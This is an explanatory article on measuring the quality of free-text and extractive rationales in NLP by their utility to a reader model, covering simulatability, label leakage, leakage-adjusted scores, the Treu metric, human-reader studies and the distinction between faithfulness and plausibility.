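# Judging explanations by utility: whether a rationale leads a model to the right answer, and what that shows about faithfulness

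## What does it mean to judge a rationale by its usefulness?

A rationale is a text that a person or a language model offers as the reason for an answer. Researchers in natural language processing collect rationales from people and train models to write them. One common way to score the quality of rationales is to give them to a model and measure how much more often the model answers correctly with them than without them.

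CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the answer the dataset counts as correct, called the *gold label*, is "have fun". A model might pick "have fun" and give this reason: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." (A person wrote that sentence for a dataset published with *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann et al., 2019).) A second model might pick "tasty" from the question and choices alone, but "have fun" when the sentence is added to its input. The usefulness score is the share of the second model's answers that change from wrong to right when rationales are added, minus the share that change from right to wrong, over a few thousand such questions.

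The *explained model* is the model that gave the answer and the rationale. The *reader* receives the rationale and then answers. Here the reader is a second model, but it could be a person or the explained model itself. *Utility* is how much better the reader predicts the gold label with the rationale than without it.

The hamburger sentence is a free-text rationale. An *extractive* rationale consists of words selected from the input, such as "hamburger with friends". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) use this same question to show that the words annotators highlighted leave out at least one step of the reasoning, which the free-text sentence supplies. Rationales also differ in when the model writes them. One written before the answer, so that the model can read it while answering, is a *chain of thought*, and one written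 after the answer is *post-hoc*.

### The assumption behind the score

Judging a rationale by its usefulness assumes that, for a given question and reader, the better of two rationales is the one that makes the reader more likely to give the gold label. An ideal rationale would lead the reader to that label every time. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying view that an explanation's core value lies in how much it helps a model to predict, not in how closely its wording or meaning matches some other explanation.

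This score does not depend on the model being explained. Yao and colleagues had no such model to consider, because they were grading explanations that people had written for five public datasets. They wanted to know whether these explanations were good training material. Leaving out the explained model matters much more when researchers apply the same score to a rationale that a model wrote about its own answer.

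Still, the assumption is attractive because it provides a standard for grading rationales. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that rationales have no definitive ground truth, since many different lines of reasoning can lead to one answer, and that existing metrics therefore measure how far a rationale supports a given label. Because the dataset specifies which answer is correct, this grading is easy, repeatable and independent of anyone's taste in explanations. But a high score shows only that the rationale supports the label, and Yao and colleagues caution that a higher score on their metric may not reflect higher quality as people perceive it.

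### Where the criterion came from

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out a taxonomy of tests for explanations. In one of them, *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Later work measures *simulatability* as how much an explanation improves the reader's predictions of the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The taxonomy also includes tests in real applications, where evaluators judge an explanation by how well people do at the end task. For example, an evaluator would judge a system that gives homework hints by the students' marks on a later test.

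The usefulness score seems to combine the two. It uses the small, repeatable prediction task from forward simulation, but its target is the correct answer, as in the end-task tests. Yao and colleagues describe their metric as an extension of simulatability, which is a fair description of the procedure, although the target is different.

Early simulation tests used people as readers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noted that forward simulation is often trivial because many explanations directly reveal the output. They tested participants on different inputs from the ones explained, and also had people predict the model's behaviour on edited versions of an input.

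Meanwhile, two datasets provided large numbers of free-text rationales. The first was *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to a corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the premise has an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis has an adult walking away "empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the annotator's explanation is that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Crowd workers saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. They found that 11% of the explanations merely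 filled in a template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and sent these back for rewriting. In a graded sample of 1,000, they found an error rate of 9.62%.

CoS-E, the dataset with the hamburger sentence, followed a year later. Rajani and colleagues showed crowd workers CommonsenseQA questions with the correct choice marked and asked why that choice was the most appropriate. The workers highlighted words in the question and then wrote a short explanation of at least four words. The first version covers 7,610 training questions and 950 validation questions, each annotated by one worker.

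In both datasets, the writers knew the gold label before writing, so they were arguing for the correct answer rather than recording how anyone arrived at it. The gold label is therefore the natural standard for data of this kind.

Rajani and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with and without explanations. BERT, a pretrained language model, answered 63.8% of the validation questions correctly without them. Accuracy rose to 65.5% when BERT had human explanations only during training, and to 89.8% when it had them during validation too. The researchers called this last comparison unfair because the people who wrote the explanations had seen the answers, and they offered it as an upper bound on the benefit. The correct answer appears outright in 58% of the explanations, a problem known as label leakage. A fairer figure in the same paper is 72.6%, which BERT reached with explanations from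 a language model that had not seen the correct answer.

### What it replaced

Researchers at the time usually graded model-written rationales by word overlap. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with one or more reference texts, so a rationale with a higher score reads more like what a human annotator wrote.

Camburu and colleagues ran into trouble with it straight away. Their first model's explanations scored 22.40 against two human references. A third human's explanations, scored against the same two references, got 22.51. By BLEU the model was as good as a person. The authors then graded the first 100 test explanations by hand, and among the cases where the model had at least predicted the right label, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for the task. A better model of theirs reached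 27.58, well *above* the human figure, with 64.27% of its explanations correct. (In fairness to BLEU, it did put the three systems they tried in the same order as the hand grading. It just gave no idea of how good any of them was.)

Two people can give different, equally good reasons for the same answer. Yao and colleagues use this point to argue against treating human explanations as a gold standard, and Wiegreffe and colleagues give it as one reason for not reporting BLEU.

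Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, raised a worse problem that more reference texts would not fix. If the gold label is A and the model predicts B, BLEU will favour an explanation that supports A, because the human references support A. In the hamburger case, suppose the model picks "indigestion". A rationale that fits this answer would mention greasy food and upset stomachs, and would share almost no words with the human reference. The sentence about a good time would match the reference perfectly while supporting an answer the model did not give.

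Experiments by Hase and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the e-SNLI task, four systems for generating explanations had nearly identical BLEU scores, between 19.41 and 20.94, but their simulatability scores ranged from −15.83 to 6.74 percentage points. Across their results, they found no correlation between the two measures. With so few systems, this is weak evidence by itself, but the argument about A and B does not depend on it.

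Extractive rationales can be evaluated without human references by testing their fidelity to the model's prediction. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes this test, which masks parts of the input to check whether the selected words suffice for the prediction and whether the prediction suffers without them. Free-text rationales can't be tested this way because their words are not in the input. They can instead be tested for simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the explained model's output from the input and the rationale. Hase and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained language model, as that reader.

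Soon afterwards, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how well models and their rationales hold up under noise. When the noise was heavy, the model's predictions degenerated, and a reader often could not simulate them. The team therefore had the reader predict the gold label instead, and measured a rationale's quality by how much it improved the reader's accuracy.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use this criterion in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, where they call it *predictive utility*. They define it as the change in task performance when a prompt includes explanations, compared with the same kind of prompt without them. The explanations accompany a few solved examples at the start of the prompt, so the model never sees an explanation for the question it has to answer. They measure faithfulness separately, with two other metrics, and test experimentally how it relates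 to utility.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this literature relies on the definition of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this could do real harm if, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in that case. They also observe that when a system learns to write explanations from human ones, plausibility is the dominant property and nothing guarantees faithfulness, and they include Rajani and colleagues'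 system as an example.

Correctness is also distinct from faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation", meaning a sound argument for the right answer. An argument's soundness does not depend on how any particular model makes its decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read only approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the explanation and the model diverge. They therefore want criteria for when an explanation is faithful *enough* to be useful in practice.

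A model's "reasoning process" is harder to define, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim to settle the question. They find that existing tests rest on a few working assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A third, which underlies the masking tests, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds this framework compelling but short on operational detail, and proposes a simpler principle, that people who read a faithful explanation should become better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still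 evaluates those methods by the same two criteria, plausibility and faithfulness.

In the hamburger example, the explained model chooses "have fun" and offers a sentence about a good time as its rationale. To measure the utility of such rationales, an experimenter runs the reader on many similar questions, once with the rationales and once without, and compares both sets of answers with the gold labels. The explained model doesn't need to run during this test. To measure plausibility, the experimenter surveys people, showing them the question, the answer and the sentence, and asking whether the sentence convinces them.

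Judging faithfulness requires finding out why the explained model chose "have fun". It may have connected eating with friends to having a good time. But "have fun" is also the only one of the three choices that is grammatical after "trying to", so a model could pick it without any information about friends or hamburgers. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to test the explained model on a *counterfactual input*, a changed version of the question. The experimenter could start by rewriting the other two choices as "taste something" and "get indigestion", so that all three fit the grammar. If the model then no longer chose "have fun", that would be a reason to suspect that it had relied on grammar.

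## How is usefulness measured, and for which reader?

The basic usefulness score is a subtraction:

*utility = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone*

Wiegreffe and colleagues call this *rationale quality* and use a pair of models as the reader. They trained one copy of T5 to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and a human rationale. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, which includes the hamburger question, the first copy got about 69% of the questions right and the second got 90.4%, so the human rationales scored 21.3 points.

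Human rationales scored only 7.8 points on e-SNLI, but the copy that saw no rationales was already right about 91% of the time, so even perfect rationales could have added only about 9 points. The e-SNLI rationales removed 86% of the errors, compared with 69% for those on CoS-E. Scores in points are therefore hard to compare across datasets or readers, because no rationale can score much above zero with a reader that already knows nearly all the answers.

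Another copy of T5 received the rationale and the answer choices but not the question. It did almost as well as the reader that also received the question on e-SNLI, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, but 5.6 points worse on the three-choice CoS-E. The remark about hamburgers and good times is an incomplete argument without its question, which is a reason to give the reader both the question and the rationale.

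### A worked example

Suppose that a reader answers 200 questions with and without rationales, with these results:

| | Right without rationale | Wrong without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with rationale** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong with rationale** | 14 | 46 |

Without rationales, the reader gets 110 + 14 = 124 of the 200 questions right, or 62%. With them, it gets 110 + 30 = 140 right, or 70%, so the utility is 8 percentage points. The 110 questions it gets right both times and the 46 it gets wrong both times don't affect the difference. The utility is therefore also (30 − 14) / 200, where 30 answers changed from wrong to right with the rationales and 14 changed from right to wrong.

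Could a gain of this size be luck? Since the same questions appear in both runs, the appropriate check is a paired one such as McNemar's test, which looks only at the 44 answers that changed. If the rationales made no difference on balance, a change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 22 would go each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

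*(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8*

A value above 3.84 turns up by chance about one time in twenty, and a value of 5.8 or more about one time in sixty, so the rationales probably helped. How much they helped is less clear, as an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 14.4 points. An experimenter who treated the two paired runs as separate samples of 200 questions would get a p-value of about 0.09 and might wrongly conclude that the rationales had no effect.

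The net score also does not show how many correct answers the rationales spoiled. A set of rationales that corrected 16 answers and spoiled none would have a utility of 8 points, and so would a set that corrected 60 and spoiled 44. McNemar's statistic is 16 for the first set and about 2.5 for the second. Anyone who reports utility should also report both counts.

### Counting probability instead of answers

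Accuracy changes only when an answer flips. A finer version of the score uses the probability that the reader assigns to the gold label:

*utility in bits = log₂ P(gold label | question, rationale) − log₂ P(gold label | question)*

If the sentence about a good time raises the reader's probability for "have fun" from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Accuracy might not change, because a reader that had the other two choices at 0.3 each was already giving the right answer. Every doubling is a gain of one bit, including a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the reader's answer would still be wrong.

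The two versions can give opposite results on whether a set of rationales helps. Suppose a model answers four three-choice questions. On three of them, the rationale raises the gold label's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, which corrects the answer and gains one bit each time. On the fourth, the rationale lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.05, which makes the answer wrong and loses four bits. Accuracy rises from one in four to three in four, but the average log-probability score is −0.25 bits. Which version is better depends on whether a confident mistake should count for more than an ordinary one.

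Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PRIMEX*, applied the log-probability version to explanations of opinions. They collected survey answers from 858 US residents, who also wrote down their reasons for some of them. Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, then predicted each person's answers to other survey questions. Opinions have no gold label, so the target was the person's own answer. The baseline prompt contained the person's demographic details and one of their opinions, and the score was the average gain in log-probability from adding the reason for that opinion. Scores ranged from −0.503 to 0.317, with a mean of 0.024. A negative score means that adding the explanation moved the model's probability away from the person's answers. The highest-scoring explanations were more than twice as long as the lowest-scoring ones and overlapped more in meaning with the test questions,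 so some of their advantage may come simply from covering more material.

### Why scores fall below zero

Utility is often negative when measured by accuracy too. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained three T5 models on the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA: one to answer from the questions alone, one to write rationales in the style of CoS-E, and one to answer from the questions and these generated rationales. The first got 57.0% right and the third got 43.9%, so the generated rationales had a utility of −13.1 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found similar results on these questions. Rationales scored −12.8 points when they came from a model that never saw the labels, and −6.1 when they came from a model that answered and explained together.

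There are at least two ways for extra text to make a reader worse. The rationale may argue for a wrong choice, and a reader that relies on rationales will follow it. Or the reader may have no practice with rationales, so that even a good one throws it off. Several of Sun and colleagues' readers took the same test with different rationales, which makes it possible to tell these apart to some extent. The table gives their accuracy in per cent with CoS-E rationales:

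| Training of the reader | Test with no rationales | Test with human rationales | Test with generated rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 57.0 | 46.1 | – |
| Questions and human rationales | 48.2 | 78.5 | – |
| Questions and generated rationales | – | 76.7 | 43.9 |

The human rationales are identical in all three rows. Compared with the 57.0% baseline, they lowered the first reader's score by 10.9 points and raised the other two readers' scores by about 20 points each. Whether they count as useful or harmful depends entirely on how the reader had learned to answer.

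The bottom row points the other way. There the reader stays the same and the rationales change, and accuracy is 33 points higher with the human ones. The reader could clearly use a helpful rationale when it got one, so most of the blame for the 43.9% seems to lie with the generated text. (Many of the human rationales contain the answer, which makes this gap look larger than it would with honest competition.)

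A reader needs little training with rationales to benefit from them. When Sun and colleagues included human rationales for only 5% of the training questions, or about 490 of them, accuracy with human rationales rose from 46.1% to 72.5%. A few hundred sentences can't teach a model much about the world, so the reader presumably learns to use the rationale in its input. Yao and colleagues came to a similar view after finding that more training data barely improved the accuracy of readers that had rationales. Fine-tuning therefore did not seem to be teaching those readers the knowledge in the explanations.

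The clearest case of a reader confused by unfamiliar text comes from QuaRTz, a dataset of two-choice questions about how quantities relate. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the accompanying statement is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. The dataset's creators designed these statements to help without revealing the answer. Yet when Sun and colleagues gave them to a reader trained only on the questions, its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 38.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A reader trained with the statements scored 81.5%. True background statements are unlikely to support the wrong answer that often, so the drop probably reflects the first reader's unfamiliarity with the statements more than their quality.

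Training a reader on rationales can make it worse at answering without them, which complicates the choice of baseline. The reader in the second row of the table got only 48.2% without rationales, because it had come to depend on them. With human rationales, it scored 30 points higher than that, but only 21.5 points higher than the reader that never had any. The two baselines differ more for ECQA, a later dataset whose longer explanations for the same questions argue for the right choice and against each wrong one. A reader trained on all of ECQA's explanations got 97.8% with them and 31.4% without them, a gain of 66 points by the first baseline and 41 by the second. The second baseline, used in Wiegreffe and colleagues' formula, seems fairer, since it doesn't count making up for a weakness that training on rationales created as part of their benefit.

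### The rationales or the reader's training?

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write explanations and used BERT as the reader. On ECQA, the reader saw one answer choice at a time with an explanation and judged whether the explanation justified or refuted the choice. Its answer was the choice that scored highest for "justify".

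BERT got 33.8% of the ECQA questions right with no explanations and 94.5% with human explanations in both training and testing. When a reader trained on human explanations received generated ones instead, its accuracy fell to 25.3%, where guessing would get 20%. After further training on generated explanations, this reader reached 46.0%. Measured as the change from BERT's accuracy without explanations, the utility of the same generator's explanations rose from −8.5 points to +12.2.

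The likely reason is that human explanations in ECQA nearly always support the gold label, so a reader trained only on them learns to follow any explanation it is given. Training on worse explanations makes it somewhat less likely to do so. To check whether the problem was just an unfamiliar style, Kunz and colleagues trained a reader only on generated explanations and tested it on human ones. It scored 52.2%, compared with 40.6% on generated explanations, so the change of style was not a major obstacle. This was still far below 94.5%, so the reader had only a limited ability to recognise reliable explanations.

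Training a model on generated explanations does not always make them helpful to it. On e-SNLI, BERT scored 89.8% without explanations. Generated explanations lowered its score to 84.4%, or to 86.6% if it had been trained on them.

The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the choice of reader. The researchers also computed macro-F1, which scores each label by how many of its cases the model finds and how often the model is right when it uses that label, then averages the scores across labels. The ECQA reader trained only on human explanations scored 51.4 when given generated explanations, while the reader without any explanations scored 37.8. The generated explanations helped with judging single choices as justified or refuted, which is apparently easier than picking the best of five, where they hurt performance.

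In the two 2022 studies, readers reached similar accuracy with generated rationales, but the rationales helped one reader and hurt the other, a contrast neither study discusses. Sun and colleagues also trained a reader on generated ECQA-style rationales, and it got 44.6% with them, close to the 46.0% in Kunz and colleagues' experiment. But without rationales, the T5 reader in the first study got 57.0% and the BERT reader in the second got 33.8%, so the utility is −12.4 and +12.2 points respectively. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the setups differ in other ways, including the generator models. Still, an explanation of middling quality will tend to help a weak reader and mislead a stronger one, and inspecting the explanation won't show which it will do.

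### Adding help in training to help at inference

Yao and colleagues responded to these differences by counting both kinds of reader. Their metric, which they call Treu, is a sum of two gains in accuracy. Write A(training, test) for a reader's accuracy, where each entry is either *plain* (no explanations) or *explained* (explanations in the input). Then:

*Treu = [A(explained, explained) − A(plain, plain)] + [A(plain, explained) − A(plain, plain)]*

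The first bracket is the gain for a reader trained with explanations, and the second is the gain for a reader given them only in testing. The sum can in theory range from −2 to 2. On ECQA, T5 scored 57.2% with no explanations, 98.9% with explanations in both training and testing, and 74.6% with explanations only in testing. The two gains are therefore 0.417 and 0.174, which add up to a Treu of 0.591.

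On e-SNLI the corresponding accuracies were 90.7%, 98.1% and 67.6%. The gain is 0.074 and the loss is 0.231, so Treu is −0.157. The researchers point out that explanations can still be useful when the total is negative, so anyone using the metric needs to look at both parts. When they broke the e-SNLI score down by label, T5's losses were all on neutral pairs, while BART, another pretrained model, also lost on contradictions. They suspect that negations such as "does not imply" confuse a model that wasn't trained with explanations, but they leave testing this to future work.

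The main argument for Treu is that it ranks the explanations in five datasets in the same order for T5 and BART: ECQA first, then the two versions of CoS-E, then e-SNLI, and last ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that defies common sense. The second bracket alone, which the researchers call simulatability even though the target is the gold label, ranks them differently for the two models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two orders differ only in the last two places, and on BART those two datasets are only 1.4 points apart. There is also no particular reason to weight the brackets equally.

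A bigger worry is that the second bracket depends on how the experimenter presents the explanation. Yao and colleagues put every task into one template, with numbered choices and the word "because" before the explanation. With this template, a T5 trained on plain questions gained 17.4 points from ECQA's human explanations and neither gained nor lost on the five-choice CoS-E. In Sun and colleagues' format, a T5 of the same size with the same kind of training lost 3.7 points on ECQA and 10.9 on CoS-E. Neither team isolated the cause, and details of training may have contributed. But if the wording around an explanation can determine whether it helps, the score of a model trained without explanations partly reflects the template.

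Treu is also awkward to apply to model-written explanations. Fine-tuning the second reader requires an explanation for every training question, and the researchers caution that this may not suit systems that were trained on those same questions.

### Prompted readers

The readers so far are small models with at most about 220 million parameters, each fine-tuned for a single task, except for Mistral 7B, which Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues prompted. Most people now prompt large language models without training them further. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compares the two types of reader. Four language models wrote explanations for 840 e-SNLI pairs, with instructions not to reveal or hint at the label. The researchers then fine-tuned four BERT-style readers on pairs with explanations and prompted three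 larger readers: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

On average, the generated explanations raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned readers by 8 to 19 points, depending on which model wrote them, but lowered the accuracy of the prompted readers by 7 to 16 points. Human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points for the fine-tuned readers and about 15 points for the prompted readers.

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the prompted models had never learned to use the explanations, and that the explanations clashed with the models' own reasoning. Both are plausible, but the experiment tests neither, and other causes are possible. The fine-tuned readers had fewer than 700 pairs to learn from, which may have left them with a weak baseline that was easier to improve. The researchers also added each explanation to the end of the hypothesis. A prompted reader could easily treat it as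 part of the hypothesis and judge whether the premise supports it too, whereas a fine-tuned reader could have learned from hundreds of examples that the explanation was separate.

The results were different on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims whose explanations summarise medical evidence. Generated explanations raised the fine-tuned readers' scores by 4 to 7 points. Only those from Llama 3 helped the prompted readers, raising their scores by 1 and 5 points in the two versions tested. The other generated explanations lowered the prompted readers' scores by 4 to 8 points, and even human explanations lowered them by about 9. So a finding about one type of explanation may not hold for another, even with the same readers.

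GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 both did best with GPT-4o mini's explanations on e-SNLI and with Llama 3's on HealthFC, so there was no sign that a model benefits most from its own explanations.

All three prompted readers date from 2024, so they are old by late 2026. Dhaini and colleagues left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 to future work. A stronger reader might be better at ignoring a bad explanation, and it would also have less to gain from a good one on tasks this easy.

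### Rationales only in the examples

In all of these tests except Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues' study of opinions, the reader sees a rationale for the question it has to answer. Rationales can instead appear only in the worked examples at the start of a prompt, as in Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues' 2026 study, or only in the training data. The reader's gain then measures whether explanations of other questions taught it something about the task, and an explanation can't help merely by naming the right choice. These gains tend to be much smaller. In Rajani and colleagues' experiment, BERT gained less than 2 points this way, compared with 26 when explanations accompanied the test questions too.

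This sort of gain also needs to be weighed against other uses of the annotators' time. Metzner (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, trained models to classify medical reports, using clinicians' rationales as additional training data. The rationales could improve performance when data was plentiful but had inconsistent effects when it was scarce. Models trained on additional reports instead did better every time. The usual formula would still assign positive utility to rationales that improved performance when data was plentiful, because it compares training with rationales to training without them, rather than to training on more labelled reports.

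### People as readers

A usefulness score from a model reader is often a stand-in for usefulness to people. In a brief check of this by Wiegreffe and colleagues, one of them scored 60 items from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automated score 82.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single annotator who knew the purpose of the study.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested rationales on human readers in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*. Five crowd workers answered each question, then read a rationale from a language model and answered again, and the team took the majority vote. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps, and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. The team chose these tasks because people are not already better at them than language models, which leaves room for the rationales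 to improve people's answers.

They called a rationale *useful* if the answer was wrong before it and right after it, *not useful* if the answer was wrong after it, and *unsure* if the answer was right both times. Of the rationales from GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, 20% were useful on StrategyQA and 16% on OpenBookQA. Across all three models in the study, the figures were 18% and 15%.

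The share of rationales that are useful, about a fifth here, is a different quantity from utility. Under the same definitions, the 200-question example has 15% useful rationales, 55% unsure and 30% not useful, yet its utility is a respectable 8 points. The StrategyQA figures are similar, at 18%, 47% and 35%. The people in the study may have gained a good deal overall, or nothing, because the "not useful" group combines people who were wrong all along with people whom the rationale misled, and the net effect depends on how many there were of each.

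Joshi and colleagues also asked whether a model that answers well writes rationales that help people, and found little sign that it does. They used Theil's U, which is 0 when knowing one variable doesn't help predict another and 1 when it determines the other. The value for the correctness of a model's answer and the usefulness of its rationale was 0.04 on StrategyQA and 0.02 on OpenBookQA. The most accurate model on StrategyQA, a fine-tuned T5, answered 67% of questions correctly but had the largest share of not-useful rationales, at 44%. GPT-3 answered 60% correctly, and 26% of its rationales were not useful. These models are several generations old, so the percentages may no longer hold.

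In one example that the team classed as useful, the question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale puts the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, about two centuries before Capone's birth, though it actually began around 1920. The date is absurd, but it led people to the right answer, which is yes.

To better measure what people learn from a rationale, the team also tested them on related questions: rephrasings, versions with the opposite answer, and questions that need similar reasoning. Useful rationales helped people answer these new questions, and unhelpful ones misled them. The researchers turned this test into an automated score by having a language model answer the related questions with the original rationale in its input. They report that this score tracks usefulness to people better than the explained model's accuracy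 does.

Asking people for their opinion of a rationale is different from measuring how well they answer with it. Kunz and colleagues asked for opinions, with three of them rating 200 items per dataset by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an explanation was factually correct and whether it gave a valid line of reasoning. On ECQA, they compared a GPT-2 model that only wrote explanations with another that also predicted labels. They found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first model's explanations and only 10.7% of the second's. Yet BERT scored about the same after training on either set of explanations, at 46.0% and 46.8%.

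The second model's explanations contained new information more often than the first's. Of the explanations that raters flagged as containing any, 64% were factually wrong. Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that even false additions can give a reader helpful context. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts that he knew were fake, and the choice under consideration is "painful memories". The first model's explanation, that painful memories are not a feeling, is sensible. The second's is a strange remark about a person who fears being embarrassed, which is poor reasoning but mentions a couple of feelings that might point towards another choice.

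Their title claims more than a comparison of two similar generators can support. On ECQA, human explanations were rated higher for validity and correctness than either generator's, and they were also by far the most useful to BERT. Sun and colleagues found a similar broad agreement between human judgments and usefulness to models. Their crowd workers judged that 86% of ECQA's explanations supplied background knowledge, against 30% of CoS-E's, and the T5 readers also gained more from ECQA. People and model readers seem to agree when one set of explanations is much better than another, but when the sets are close in quality, a person's rating is a poor guide to which one will help a model more.

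## What if the rationale gives the answer away?

For the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, Jiang and colleagues deliberately wrote rationales that stated only the answer. When the question was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the rationale was "The answer is True." These rationales had a utility of 40.6 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for the relevant facts that come with the dataset. For the Chuck Norris question, those facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses.

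This result follows from the formula for utility. A reader that can copy the answer from its input can get every question right, so no rationale could have higher utility than one that states the answer. The 40.6 points are presumably the difference between the reader's unaided accuracy, about 59%, and 100%. When a rationale gives actual reasons instead, the reader still has to infer the answer and will sometimes make mistakes.

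A rationale *leaks the label* when it states or paraphrases the answer, so that the reader can copy the answer without needing a reason for it. The crudest leak is "The answer is True." A more natural one is the *vacuous rationale*, which only joins the question and the answer into one sentence, such as "People who eat a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun." In Jiang and colleagues' test, vacuous rationales, such as one saying that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, had a utility of 37.6 points, almost as high as the bare answer and nearly three times as high as the facts.

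### How common is leakage?

A rationale can leak the answer without repeating its wording, so Hase and colleagues gave T5 the explanation without the question and counted the explanation as leaking if T5 could still predict the answer. By this estimate, about 85% of human explanations leak in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI.

These figures include some lucky guesses, since a reader choosing among three answers would be right about a third of the time with no information. In e-SNLI, the wording of the explanation is also a strong clue to the answer. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to go with entailment and those of the form "A is not a B" with contradiction. A reader can pick up this pattern without considering what A and B are.

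Hase and colleagues don't think that leaking makes an explanation bad. If an explanation supports its conclusion well, someone who reads only the explanation can often guess the conclusion. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" would probably leak by their test, because "have fun" is the only choice that resembles a good time. That resemblance also makes the sentence a decent reason for choosing "have fun".

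Crowd workers seemed to prefer leaking explanations too. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could name the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers were surprised that this predicted ratings better than whether T5 was right when it had both the question and the explanation. Throwing out every leaking explanation would remove most of the data, including many of the explanations people like best. The corrections below try to keep these explanations while discounting what the leak contributes.

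### Averaging over two groups

Hase and colleagues distinguish three ways for a reader to arrive at the right prediction. It may be able to guess from the question alone, it may copy the answer from the explanation, or it may use what the explanation says about the question. Only the third reflects well on the explanation. To remove the first, they subtract the reader's result without the explanation, as the ordinary score does. To control for the second, they split the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups and give each group equal weight:

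*LAS = ½ × (average gain over leaking items + average gain over non-leaking items)*

LAS stands for *leakage-adjusted simulatability*. The gain on an item is 1 if the explanation changes the reader's prediction from wrong to right, −1 if it changes it from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The original version counts a prediction as right if it matches the explained model's answer, but the same calculation works with the gold label.

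Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and have an average gain of 0.20, while the other 10 have an average gain of −0.10. The raw gain is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.17. LAS averages the two groups equally, so it is (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05. The raw gain makes the explanations look quite helpful, but LAS is much lower because most of the benefit came from explanations that gave the answer away.

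The adjustment can make a large difference. One system that Hase and colleagues tested on CommonsenseQA answered the question first and then wrote an explanation. With these explanations, the reader predicted 92.3% of the system's answers, slightly more than the 90.1% of people's answers it predicted with human explanations. But the system's explanations had a LAS score of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

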